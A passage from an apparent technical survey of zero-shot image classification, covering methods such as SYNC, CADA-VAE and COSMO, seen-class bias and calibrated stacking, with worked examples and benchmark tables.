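Suppose horse and tiger are seen classes, and zebra and bobcat are unseen classes. From horse, the walk goes to zebra with probability 0.8 and to tiger with probability 0.2. From tiger, it goes to bobcat with probability 0.5, to zebra with 0.3 and to horse with 0.2. A walk that starts at horse ends at zebra 90% of the time and at bobcat 10%, although horse and bobcat have no direct link. If an image has first-step probabilities of 0.6 for horse and 0.4 for tiger, its walk ends at zebra 73% of the time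 and at bobcat 27%.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with 800 seen and 200 unseen classes, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. Adding the graph to ConSE, the weighted mix of seen classes, raised accuracy from 28.5% to 36.5%. Combining ConSE and DeViSE helped only with the graph. Using both outputs in the graph gave 41.0%, while averaging their scores without it gave 30.2%, less than the 31.8% of DeViSE alone.

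Fu and colleagues argue that the graph inherently solves projection domain shift, because it does not compare a displaced image directly with an unseen class vector. The graph may make such displacements less harmful, since the image only has to lie near the right seen classes. But it is built entirely from class vectors, so it contains no information about how an attribute looks in a new class. The method also does not address bias toward seen classes, because the walk can only stop at an unseen class. On AWA1, where the graph reached 66.0%, Fu and colleagues concede that 50 class vectors are too few to capture the structure of the space.

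### Classifiers built from shared parts

SYNC aligns the class vectors with a space of classifiers instead of a space of images. *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning* (Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues, 2016) treats each class's linear classifier w_c, which has one weight per visual feature, as a point in a "model space". Classes that are close in the semantic space should have classifiers that are close in the model space.

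To connect the spaces, they introduce R "phantom" classes, which correspond to no real objects. Each has a position b_r in the semantic space and a base classifier v_r in the model space. The link between real class c and phantom class r has the weight

s_cr = exp(−‖a_c − b_r‖²/σ²) / Σ_k exp(−‖a_c − b_k‖²/σ²)

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The classifier of every real class, seen or unseen, is then the weighted average

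w_c = Σ_r s_cr v_r

Training adjusts the base classifiers so that these averages classify the seen classes correctly. For a new class, the method computes the weights from the class vector and uses them to average the base classifiers. With phantom classes at horse (1, 0) and tiger (0, 1) and σ = 1, a class at (0.3, 0.9) has squared distances of 1.30 and 0.10, so its classifier gives 23% of the weight to the horse base classifier and 77% to the tiger one.

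The phantom classes lie in the span of the seen class vectors, so the part of an unseen class vector outside that span adds the same amount to its distance from every phantom class. This amount cancels in the formula for s_cr. SYNC therefore avoids the fixed penalty that nearest-neighbour search puts on such unseen classes, but it also ignores the attributes that the seen classes left undetermined.

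With GoogLeNet features, the best versions of SYNC reached 72.9% on AWA1, 54.7% on CUB and 62.8% on SUN in the conventional test. These results also predate the clean split. On the ImageNet classes within two steps of a seen class, SYNC's first guess was right 10.5% of the time, against 8.3% for ConSE with the same features and word vectors. Its lead was larger with 20 guesses, 52.0% to 41.7%. On all 20,345 unseen classes, their first guesses were about equally poor, at 1.4% for SYNC and 1.3% for ConSE.

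Most of these experiments used as many phantom classes as seen ones, but 60% to 70% of that number worked about as well. The choice of class vector mattered much more. In one version on AWA1, accuracy was 42.2% with word vectors of 100 numbers, 57.5% with 1,000 numbers, 69.7% with attributes, and 76.3% with attributes and the longer word vectors together. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper, also predicts a typical visual example of each unseen class, which other zero-shot methods can use as an improved class vector.

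Preserving the structure did not remove the bias toward seen classes. On AWA2, SYNC had U = 10.0% and S = 90.5%. Averaging contributes to this bias. If σ is very small and each phantom class coincides with a seen class, every seen class uses only its own base classifier. An unseen class's score is then an average of seen-class scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them, so U would be zero apart from ties. A larger σ relaxes this limit because the seen classifiers become averages too.

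### Two autoencoders with a common latent space

*Generalized Zero- and Few-Shot Learning via Aligned Variational Autoencoders* (Schönfeld, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2018) maps images and class vectors into a third, 64-dimensional space. Its method, CADA-VAE, uses one variational autoencoder (VAE) for visual features and another for class vectors. Each VAE's encoder turns an input into a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. The model draws a random vector z from that distribution, and a decoder rebuilds the input from z.

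Each VAE first learns to reconstruct its own input. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that keeps the encoded distributions close to a standard normal one. At this stage, nothing makes the VAEs encode a photograph of a horse and the horse's class vector to the same place in the latent space.

**Cross-reconstruction** connects the two. The class-vector decoder has to rebuild the class vector from an encoded image, and the image decoder has to rebuild the image's features from the encoded class vector:

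L_CA = |a − D_a(E_x(x))| + |x − D_x(E_a(a))|

Here E and D are the encoders and decoders for images (x) and class vectors (a). Like SAE's decoder, the second term can at best recover a typical image of the class.

**Distribution matching** compares the encoded distributions directly. For an image and the vector of its class, the loss is the Wasserstein distance, which for these normal distributions is

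L_DA = √(‖μ_x − μ_a‖² + ‖σ_x − σ_a‖²)

If the means differ by 0.3 in one dimension and 0.4 in another and the spreads are equal, the loss is 0.5. The reconstruction terms prevent both encoders from giving the same distribution for every class, which would make the loss zero but the code useless.

The full loss is L_VAE + γL_CA + δL_DA. Training lasts 100 passes through the data. The weight δ grows between passes 6 and 22, γ between passes 21 and 75, and β until pass 90. Schönfeld and colleagues delay the β penalty because at full strength it would smooth out the code before the VAEs had learned anything useful.

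None of these terms compares one class with another. CADA-VAE aligns small clouds around individual points. Classes with similar vectors end up close together only because the encoder tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs.

After training, the method encodes the class vector of each unseen class and draws 400 random vectors from the resulting distribution. For each seen class, it draws 200 vectors from encoded training images. It then trains an ordinary softmax classifier on these vectors, with every class as a possible answer. To classify a photograph, the method maps it into the latent space with the image encoder and applies the classifier. Generators of artificial image features use the same strategy in the larger visual space.

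Schönfeld and colleagues measured the contribution of the two alignment losses on CUB.

| Alignment loss | U (%) | S (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching only | 43.8 | 48.1 | 45.8 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 48.1 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Both | 51.6 | 53.5 | 52.4 |

Cross-reconstruction was the more useful loss, and adding distribution matching to it raised H by 2.2 points. The comparison has no version with neither loss, so it does not measure their total effect. When Schönfeld and colleagues added a few labelled images of each unseen class, the three versions ranked in the same order on CUB and SUN but did not differ significantly on the animal datasets. They attribute the lack of difference to the animals' image features, which already separate the classes well.

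The number of samples mattered more than either loss. H on CUB was 38% with 100 vectors for every class, but 52% with 50 per seen class and 100 per unseen class. Drawing new vectors throughout training, instead of using a fixed set, also gave 52% with equal numbers for seen and unseen classes. Reaching 52% therefore does not always require more samples for unseen classes, but a fixed set needs careful balancing.

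A comparison with ALE, the older bilinear method, shows where the gains occurred. Both methods used ResNet features and the clean split. C is conventional accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | C (%) | U (%) | S (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | ALE | 62.5 | 14.0 | 81.8 | 23.9 |
| AWA2 | CADA-VAE | 64.0 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| CUB | ALE | 54.9 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| CUB | CADA-VAE | 60.4 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 52.4 |
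| SUN | ALE | 58.1 | 21.8 | 33.1 | 26.3 |
| SUN | CADA-VAE | 61.8 | 47.2 | 35.7 | 40.6 |

On AWA2, U rose by 42 points while conventional accuracy rose by only 1.5. CADA-VAE was hardly better at telling unseen animals apart, but it assigned far fewer of them to seen classes, probably because its final classifier trains on examples of both seen and unseen classes. On CUB, conventional accuracy rose by 5.5 points, so the common space probably also helped to tell unseen birds apart.

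### Keeping the class structure of CLIP

CLIP already places images and text in a shared space, so the problem is to adapt it to the seen classes without reducing its accuracy on the unseen ones. On AWA2, CLIP alone had U = 77.7%. CoOp, which learns a text prompt from images of the seen classes, lowered U to 69.4%.

In 2024, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *TPR* (short for Topology-Preserving Reservoirs), addressed this with a loss on the relations between classes. Their method adds trainable layers to a frozen CLIP and describes images and texts by their similarity to a "reservoir" of 5,996 attribute words and a few hundred learned vectors. For every pair of classes, including the unseen ones, it computes the cosine similarity of their descriptions in CLIP's original space, w_ij, and in the new attribute space, w̃_ij. The loss is the negative Pearson correlation between the two sets of similarities:

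L_tp = −corr(w_ij, w̃_ij)

Chen and colleagues describe this as maintaining the angles between classes, but the angles can change somewhat without lowering the correlation. If every value of 1 − cosine doubled, the correlation would still be 1. The loss preserves the relative spacing of the classes only on the text side, so it relies on CLIP's text structure already matching how the classes look.

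TPR had the highest H on 11 of 12 datasets in a comparison where all methods used the same version of CLIP. Its U was higher than unadapted CLIP's on nine datasets, rising from 51.2% to 64.5% on a flower dataset, for example. On the three standard zero-shot datasets, however, U fell below CLIP's, from 77.7% to 76.8% on AWA2, from 29.6% to 26.9% on CUB and from 49.5% to 45.4% on SUN. TPR still lost less accuracy on unseen classes than CoOp did on AWA2 and CUB.

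In the AWA2 ablation, adding the new structural loss raised U from 72.4% to 76.8% and H from 78.1% to 81.6%. A different loss, which pushes the class descriptions to be perpendicular to one another, raised H to 80.6%, about 70% of the same gain, even though it discards the similarities between classes. Much of the improvement on AWA2 may therefore come from restraining the adapted model in some way, rather than from preserving CLIP's structure. On CUB, the perpendicular loss gave no gain, while the structural loss raised H by 0.8 points.

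Related losses have other uses. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) preserves CLIP's similarities while translating its vectors into named concepts, so that people can see what a prediction relies on. In *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space*, You, Kang and Jung (2025) extend CLIP to more languages. They argue that earlier extensions aligned individual examples but neglected the overall geometry. They compare this geometry using persistent homology, which tracks clusters and loops in a set of points.

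### Matching with no paired examples

If the two structures agreed perfectly, and no two classes had interchangeable positions, one could match images to names without a single labelled example. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested how close current models come to this. They average the image vectors of each class and, separately, the text vectors of each class name. They then look for the one-to-one matching π that minimises

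Σ_{i,j} (‖x_i − x_j‖ − ‖y_π(i) − y_π(j)‖)²

where x_i is the average image vector of class i and y_π(i) is the text vector matched to it.

Suppose the distances between image averages are 2 for cat and dog, 8 for cat and airplane, and 9 for dog and airplane. The corresponding distances between names are 3, 8 and 10. Counting each pair once, the squared differences add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for the correct matching. The sum rises to 6 if the names "cat" and "dog" are swapped, and to 62 if "dog" and "airplane" are swapped. The airplane is therefore easy to identify, but cats and dogs are easy to confuse. If the text model put "dog" closer to "airplane" than "cat" is, swapping "cat" and "dog" would give a smaller sum than the correct matching. One labelled photograph of a cat would rule out that error, so ordinary zero-shot classification, which has labelled seen classes, is a much easier problem.

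With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible matchings, few enough to check them all. Schnaus and colleagues checked them for pairings of more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. Most pairings beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions. With one language model, it reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of ten everyday classes. It reached 100% with another language model on CINIC-10, which has the same classes. The type of training mattered more than model size.

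The matching has to be at the global minimum, or close to it. On a CIFAR-10 problem where the global minimum matched every class correctly, two standard methods that found only local minima matched 34% and 38% of the classes correctly.

These tests use labels to decide which images to average, though not to match the averages to names. Schnaus and colleagues also built a classifier that used no labelled images. They grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters automatically and matched the cluster centres to the ten names. The best pairing of vision and language models classified 51.1% of images correctly. The same vision model reached 37.3% with a different language model.

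Results for more than ten classes are harder to interpret. The researchers used subsets of CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. For each size, they chose the subsets on which visual and text distances agreed best, which requires knowing the correct matches. The results therefore show that some sets of up to about 40 classes can be matched accurately, but not that a typical set can. Accuracy fell as the sets grew. CLIP's image encoder did best at most sizes, probably because it was trained on captions.

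Agreement between the structures is also weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may seem. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the correct pairs, the measured agreement fell steadily, but it also fell for untrained networks and raw pixels, from a lower starting level. Photographs of related classes often have similar colours, such as the green backgrounds of farm animals, which is enough to make some visual distances follow the semantic ones.

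Schnaus and colleagues give several reasons why blind matching fails. Some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no characteristic appearance. Others have different neighbours in the two spaces, and classes in symmetrical positions can be swapped without making the match worse. Computing time is also a limit, because it grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. Matching 100 classes takes about 98 times as long as matching 40, and at 100 their solver could no longer prove that it had found the best matching.

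## Bias toward seen classes and its correction

Seen-class bias is a classifier's tendency to assign images of unseen classes to seen classes in the generalised test, where every class is a possible answer. It can reduce accuracy on unseen classes almost to zero, even for a method that separates those classes well in the conventional test. Subtracting a single constant from the scores of all seen classes recovers much of the lost accuracy.

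### The size of the bias

Chao and colleagues ran the same classifiers in both tests. In the table, C is conventional accuracy, and "seen only" is accuracy on seen-class images when only seen classes are possible answers. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Method | C | U | Seen only | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | DAP | 51.1 | 2.4 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| AWA1 | ConSE | 63.7 | 9.5 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
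| AWA1 | SYNC | 73.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| CUB | DAP | 38.8 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| CUB | ConSE | 35.8 | 1.8 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| CUB | SYNC | 54.4 | 13.2 | 73.0 | 72.0 |

On AWA1, adding the 40 seen classes as possible answers lowered SYNC's accuracy on images of unseen classes by 73 points, to 0.4%, while adding the ten unseen classes did not lower its accuracy on images of seen classes. The longer list of possible answers cannot explain the drop, because random guessing among all 50 classes would be right 2% of the time.

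These experiments used the old AWA1 split, but Xian and colleagues found the same collapse in accuracy on unseen classes (U) on the clean split of AWA2. ALE's U of 14.0% was the second highest among the methods they tested there, after DeViSE's 17.1%. DAP got 46.1% right in the conventional test, but its U was 0.0%, while its accuracy on seen classes (S) was 84.7%.

### Why seen classes win

The classifier for a seen class trains on images of other seen classes as negative examples, but never on images of unseen classes. A horse classifier is trained to reject tigers and pandas but not zebras. Chao and colleagues give this as the reason for the collapse. Consistent with this, the ordinary classifiers they trained on labelled images of all ImageNet-2K classes had balanced accuracies without correction. Those classifiers also had positive examples of every class, so the comparison does not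 isolate the effect of the negative ones. Artificial image features can supply the missing examples, and *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) lists a smaller bias toward seen classes as a benefit of that approach.

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* that training on only some of the classes is enough to create the bias. They took a network that already recognised every class and trained it further on about half of the classes. On two ImageNet variants, one of artworks and one of sketches, average accuracy on the trained classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the omitted classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. But when the network could choose only among the omitted classes, its accuracy on them rose early in training and then stayed stable, because their scores had fallen together and kept their order.

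The network had learned the omitted classes earlier, so they were not unseen in the zero-shot sense. The later training also included their scores, always as wrong answers, whereas the ranking losses of DeViSE and ALE leave out unseen classes. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can arise without any loss of knowledge about the omitted classes, but not that zero-shot methods acquire it in exactly this way.

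Regression adds to the problem by shrinking its predictions toward the origin, which Shigeto et al. and Zhang et al. identify as a cause of hubs. For the earlier photograph of a zebra, the predicted values for hooves, stripes and black-and-white colouring were (0.6, 0.5, 0.3). This prediction is closer to horse (1, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 0.50, than to zebra (1, 1, 1), at 0.90. Doubling it to (1.2, 1.0, 0.6) would change the distances to 1.40 and 0.20, and the photograph would be correctly classified as a zebra.

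Shrinkage biases predictions toward seen classes only if unseen classes tend to lie further from the centre than seen ones, which is plausible when the centre is the average of the seen class vectors.

Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, fitted ridge regression in both directions to the same AWA2 features and attributes. H was 8.3% when they predicted attributes from images and 44.3% when they predicted image features from attributes. Some of this gain was unrelated to bias, because conventional accuracy also rose, from 49.7% to 68.9%. But when they used a constant to correct the bias in both versions, the difference in H shrank from 36 points to 15, so more than half of the advantage came from a weaker bias.

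The comparison does not prove that shrinkage was responsible. Le Cacheux and colleagues had scaled every class vector to length 1, which rules out uniform shrinkage toward the origin as the explanation, but not shrinkage toward the average of the seen class vectors. Reversing the regression also removes the fixed penalty on unseen class vectors that lie partly outside the span of the seen ones.

A third cause is that the learned map fits seen classes more closely. On AWA2, Le Cacheux and colleagues found larger errors in predicted attributes for images of unseen classes than for images of seen classes. They attribute this to the choice of training classes, because a different set would give a different map, and this variation matters most for classes outside the set. In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) plotted images that a model had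 mapped to word vectors. Most seen classes formed tight clusters around their own words, but images of cats, an unseen class, landed near "dog" and "horse".

The bias does not necessarily come from the visual features. The standard benchmark trains only the map and keeps the network that computes the features fixed. Mai and colleagues instead trained the network, then assigned each image to the class whose average features were closest, a rule that depends only on the features. Accuracy on the classes omitted from this training rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet variants and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home, a set of household and office objects. The improvement was smaller when the trained classes were all animals and the omitted ones included objects such as trucks and televisions.

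### Subtracting a constant

Chao and colleagues call their correction calibrated stacking. It chooses the class with the highest value of

F(x, a_c) − γ·1[c is seen]

where the bracket equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one, and γ is the same for every image. A very large γ rules out all seen classes, as in the conventional test. A very negative γ rules out all unseen ones.

In the zebra example, let the score be minus the squared distance. The photograph scores −0.50 for horse and −0.90 for zebra, so any γ above 0.40 changes the answer to zebra. A photograph of a horse with predicted attributes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) scores −0.06 for horse and −1.66 for zebra, so it is still classified as a horse until γ exceeds 1.60. Any γ between 0.40 and 1.60 classifies both photographs correctly.

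Expanding the squares shows what the constant does. If s and b are the predicted values for stripes and black-and-white colouring, horse leads zebra by

(1 − s)² − s² + (1 − b)² − b² = 2(1 − s − b)

The hoof value cancels because both animals have hooves. Without a correction, zebra scores higher than horse only if s + b is above 1. Calibrated stacking with a constant of γ lowers this threshold to 1 − γ/2, so less evidence is required to classify an image as a zebra rather than a horse.

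If a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, subtracting γ from the seen classes' scores multiplies the ratio of any unseen class's probability to any seen class's probability by e^γ, or about 2.7 when γ is 1. Chao and colleagues therefore interpret γ as a prior belief about how likely an image is to show an unseen class.

Calibrated stacking is still in use. Peng and colleagues apply it to cosine similarities, and *Hyperbolic Multimodal Generative Representation Learning for Generalized Zero-Shot Multimodal Information Extraction* (2026) applies it outside image classification. Wang and colleagues instead make a similar shift during training, with an extra loss term that moves some probability from the seen classes to the unseen ones for each training image, even though the correct answer is a seen class. Unlike calibrated stacking, this requires the unseen classes' vectors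 during training.

### The seen-unseen accuracy curve

Raising γ can only increase the unseen-class accuracy U and decrease the seen-class accuracy S. Plotting U against S for every γ gives the seen-unseen accuracy curve.

Adding two more photographs to the example gives a small curve. A poorly lit zebra with predicted attributes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is classified correctly once γ exceeds 1.20. A horse standing in the striped shadow of a fence, with predicted attributes (0.8, 0.4, 0.3), is misclassified once γ exceeds 0.60.

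| γ | U, zebra photographs (%) | S, horse photographs (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.40 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| 0.60 to 1.20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.20 to 1.60 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| above 1.60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

No single γ classifies all four photographs correctly, because any γ large enough for the poorly lit zebra is too large for the shaded horse. The area under this curve equals the share of zebra–horse pairs for which some γ classifies both photographs correctly, which here is three of four, or 0.75.

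This reading holds in general and gives an upper limit on the area. A pair can count only if the unseen-class image is classified correctly among the unseen classes and the seen-class image among the seen classes, so the area cannot exceed C multiplied by the "seen only" accuracy. It falls below that limit to the extent that classifying unseen-class images correctly requires a γ large enough to cause errors on seen-class images.

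The area does not depend on any one γ, so it is useful for choosing a method's other settings. When Chao and colleagues chose SYNC's settings by area instead of by its separate accuracies on seen and unseen classes, its area on AWA1 rose from 0.551 to 0.583. But a working system needs a single value of γ, and the area cannot be used to choose it.

### Choosing the constant without unseen images

The task does not allow γ to be chosen on images of the unseen classes, so Le Cacheux and colleagues treat some seen classes as unseen. On AWA2, they train on 27 of the 40 seen classes and validate on images of the other 13, together with held-out images of the 27. They choose the γ that gives the highest H on these validation images, then retrain on all 40 classes and keep the same γ for the test.

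They applied this procedure to eight methods. The table gives H, in per cent, on the clean splits for four of them.

| Method | AWA2, uncorrected | AWA2, corrected | CUB, uncorrected | CUB, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, images to attributes | 8.3 | 47.3 | 18.2 | 34.3 |
| Regression, attributes to images | 44.3 | 62.7 | 32.5 | 41.9 |
| ALE | 26.9 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| SYNC | 30.6 | 61.0 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
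| Average of all eight | 28.2 | 56.7 | 28.5 | 41.1 |

The correction doubled the average H on AWA2, and every corrected method did better than the best uncorrected one. Comparing methods by uncorrected H therefore mostly measures how biased they are.

The weight penalty λ also affects the balance. Accuracy on seen classes tends to fall as λ grows, while accuracy on unseen classes in the conventional test peaks at an intermediate value. A λ chosen for the conventional test is therefore usually too large for the generalised one. Choosing λ again with γ applied raised the average H by a further 0.4 points on AWA2 and 1.1 on CUB.

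With both adjustments, regression from attributes to images reached 64.0% on AWA2. This is about the same as the 63.9% reached by CADA-VAE, the pair of aligned autoencoders described earlier, which needs the unseen class vectors when it trains its final classifier. A linear map and one constant were therefore enough to achieve much of CADA-VAE's advantage over older methods on AWA2. On CUB, CADA-VAE remained well ahead, reaching 52.4% compared with 43.5% for regression.

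The procedure assumes that the pretend-unseen classes resemble the real unseen classes. This is doubtful for aPY, which has few classes, some much larger than others. DeViSE's conventional accuracy on aPY averaged 55.2% on the validation classes but 29.0% on the test classes, so settings that suit one group may not suit the other.

Mai and colleagues tested two ways to set the constant for their retrained networks. The first measures the average difference in score between wrong trained classes and omitted classes on the training images. The second splits the trained classes into two groups, treats one as omitted, and balances the accuracies of the two. On a collection of eight image datasets, the uncorrected network was 86.4% accurate on trained classes and 39.1% on omitted ones. The first method set the constant too low, giving accuracies of 85.3% and 48.2%. The second set it too high,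 giving 47.1% and 67.8%, and accuracy over all images fell below that of the uncorrected network. The best constant, which they found using the test images, gave 75.6% and 62.8%.

Even a constant that maximizes H may be wrong for a given use, because H weights seen and unseen classes equally. In *Adaptive Confidence Smoothing for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, Atzmon and Chechik (2018) applied calibrated stacking to LAGO, a classifier that combines groups of related attributes. On AWA1, U rose by 23.6 points and S fell by 5.4. If these accuracies hold for the images a system receives, the correction raises overall accuracy only when more than 5.4 / (23.6 + 5.4) = 19% of the images show unseen classes. On CUB, where U rose by 18.5 points and S fell by 11.1, the share must exceed 38%. If a wildlife camera recorded a new species once in a thousand pictures, either correction would increase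 the number of classification errors.

### Deciding first whether a class is seen

A gate classifies an image as belonging to a seen or an unseen class, and a separate classifier for that group then predicts the class. Calibrated stacking is such a gate, because it treats an image as unseen when the best unseen score plus γ exceeds the best seen score. Other gates use different evidence.

In 2013, Socher and colleagues built an early gate for separating images of seen and unseen classes. They mapped each image to a 50-dimensional word vector and modeled each seen class as a Gaussian centered on its word vector. The gate classified an image as unseen if it fell where the density of these Gaussians was low. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, leaving out two of the ten classes. With a threshold that kept accuracy on seen classes at 70%, accuracy on the unseen classes was between 15% and 30%,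 depending on the pair, compared with 10% by chance.

Chao and colleagues compared this gate with calibrated stacking on the same classifiers. With SYNC, the area under the curve on AWA1 was 0.424 for the gate and 0.583 for calibrated stacking. On CUB, it was 0.199 for the gate and 0.356 for calibrated stacking. A second gate from the same 2013 work compares an image's distance to nearby training images with the distances typical among those images. It reached at most 0.373 on AWA1 and 0.224 on CUB. Chao and colleagues suggest that both gates model the seen classes as a whole and so lose the differences between classes that the classifier's own scores contain.

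Xian and colleagues also tested the 2013 method with and without a gate. On AWA2, the gate raised accuracy on unseen classes (U) from 0.5% to 8.7% and lowered accuracy on seen classes (S) by only one point. On CUB, it lowered U from 7.2% to 4.7%. They caution that the gated version had extra information about whether images came from training or test classes, so even its improved result on AWA2 can't be compared fairly with those of other methods.

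Atzmon and Chechik's method, COSMO, makes the decision gradual. It combines a classifier of seen classes with a zero-shot classifier of unseen ones:

p(y) = p(y | seen) p(seen) + p(y | unseen) p(unseen)

The gate estimates p(seen) from each classifier's highest few class probabilities, sorted by size so that the estimate does not depend on which classes they belong to. To train the gate without images from unseen classes, Atzmon and Chechik hold out some seen classes and use their images as examples of "unseen".

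A classifier often gives a confident answer to an image from outside its own classes, which can overwhelm the other classifier. COSMO reduces this confidence by mixing in equal probabilities for all classes:

p′(y | unseen) = p(unseen) p(y | unseen) + (1 − p(unseen)) / (number of unseen classes)

and likewise for the seen classes. Suppose an AWA2 photograph shows a cow, which is a seen class, and the gate gives p(seen) = 0.6. The seen classifier gives cow a probability of 0.5, while the unseen classifier gives dolphin 0.95. Without smoothing, dolphin wins by 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With smoothing over ten unseen and 40 seen classes, dolphin falls to 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.18 and cow to 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.19, so cow wins narrowly.

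The next table compares the two corrections on LAGO, with all figures in per cent.

| Dataset | Method | U | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | LAGO, uncorrected | 21.8 | 73.6 | 33.7 |
| AWA1 | LAGO with a constant | 45.4 | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| AWA1 | LAGO in COSMO | 52.8 | 80.0 | 63.6 |
| SUN | LAGO, uncorrected | 18.8 | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| SUN | LAGO with a constant | 41.7 | 25.9 | 31.9 |
| SUN | LAGO in COSMO | 44.9 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
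| CUB | LAGO, uncorrected | 24.6 | 64.8 | 35.6 |
| CUB | LAGO with a constant | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 |
| CUB | LAGO in COSMO | 44.4 | 57.8 | 50.2 |

The constant alone provided 70% of COSMO's gain in H on AWA1 and 84% on CUB, but less than half on SUN. Some of the remainder comes from the separate classifier of seen classes. COSMO has a higher S than uncorrected LAGO on AWA1 and SUN, and no correction that favours unseen classes could raise S using LAGO's own scores. A version with the same two classifiers and a simple threshold on the highest class probability reached an H of 58.3% on AWA1 and 35.1% on SUN, more than LAGO with a constant. On CUB it reached 44.6%, less than LAGO with a constant.

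COSMO's gate still mistakes many images from unseen classes for seen ones. On validation data, with a threshold that recognised 95% of seen-class images as seen, it also labelled as seen 45.5% of the images from held-out classes on AWA1, 72.0% on CUB and 77.5% on SUN. CUB and SUN are the hardest because many of their classes look alike. In CUB, for example, a new bird looks much like a known one.

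A method can improve the curve but give a worse result at the chosen threshold. When Atzmon and Chechik combined COSMO with a classifier trained on artificial features, the area under the curve on AWA1 rose from 0.461 to 0.559, but H fell from 59.6% to 57.5%. They attribute the fall to a threshold that was best on the validation classes but not on the test classes.

*A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (Chew, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) applied gates to handwritten words. The test has 8,407 words, 509 of them unseen. Each word's class vector lists its letters, letter shapes and letter pairs by position. The baseline, the network Pho(SC)Net with nearest-neighbour search, had U = 77% and S = 93%.

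They trained 21 such networks, leaving a different random tenth of the seen words out of each one's training set. Each network has its own gate of 50 small classifiers, which vote on whether a word was in that network's training set. Because the votes lean toward "seen", a simple majority would keep the bias. In the best version, the gate treats a word as seen only if all 50 classifiers vote "seen". The network then searches only the group of words its gate chose, and the final answer is the most common one among the 21 networks. This raised U to 93.1% and lowered S to 90.3%.

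An example with independent votes shows why a high threshold helps. If each of 50 classifiers mislabels an unseen word as seen 60% of the time, a majority will make that mistake about 90% of the time, but 40 or more will make it only 0.2% of the time. If each also recognises seen words 95% of the time, a threshold of 40 votes still accepts almost all seen words. Chew and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for independent classifiers. Real classifiers that train on overlapping data make some of the same mistakes, so extra votes help less than they would if the classifiers were independent.

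The gain of 16 points on unseen words may not all come from the gates. The baseline is a single network, while the new system combines 21, and combining networks can improve accuracy by itself. The comparison also omits a version that subtracts a constant from the seen words' scores. A smaller system with five networks and gates that use only 15 numbers per word still reached U = 90.5% and S = 85.0%.

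Other work varies the correction by input. *Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Point Cloud Segmentation with Evidence-Based Dynamic Calibration* (2025) labels the points in 3D scans and replaces the constant with an adjustment based on the model's uncertainty about each point.

### Errors that a constant cannot repair

Calibrated stacking changes every seen score by the same amount, so it never changes the order of the unseen classes. The earlier zebra, whose hooves are hidden by tall grass, has predicted attributes (0.4, 0.5, 0.3). Its squared distances are 0.50 to tiger, 0.90 to skunk and 1.10 to zebra. The answer is tiger when γ is below 0.40 and skunk when γ is larger, but never zebra. A perfect gate would not help either, because it would only establish that the animal belongs to an unseen class.

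This is why U can never exceed the conventional accuracy, which is 62.5% for ALE on AWA2.

The area under the curve shows how much of the error comes from confusion within the seen and unseen groups. For SYNC on AWA1, this confusion limits the area to 0.734 × 0.810 = 0.59, and the measured area was 0.551. That is 0.45 below a perfect classifier. About 0.41 of the gap comes from confusing unseen classes with one another or seen classes with one another, and only about 0.04 comes from images that no common constant can place in the right group. On CUB, SYNC's limit is 0.40 and its area was 0.356. ConSE fell further below its limit on CUB, with an area of 0.190 against 0.25, so correcting with a single constant does not work equally well for every method.

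Mai and colleagues' results on Office-Home also show a gap that remains even with the best possible constant. Choosing γ on the test images gave 79.1% accuracy on the trained classes and 66.9% on the omitted ones. A network trained on labelled images of all the classes reached 81.2% and 82.9%. The corrected network was therefore about two points behind on the trained classes and 16 points behind on the omitted ones, even though it had learned the omitted classes before.

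## Generating features for unseen classes

Calibrated stacking corrects seen-class bias by changing the scores after training. Feature generation instead creates artificial visual features for the unseen classes, so that an ordinary classifier can train on examples of every class.

The method has two stages:

1. Train a generator G on the seen classes. It takes a class vector a and a list of random numbers z, and returns a vector of visual features x̃ = G(z, a). Training makes its output for each seen class resemble the features of that class's real images.
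2. Give the generator the class vector of each unseen class, with many different lists of random numbers. Then train a softmax classifier on these artificial features together with the real features of the seen classes.

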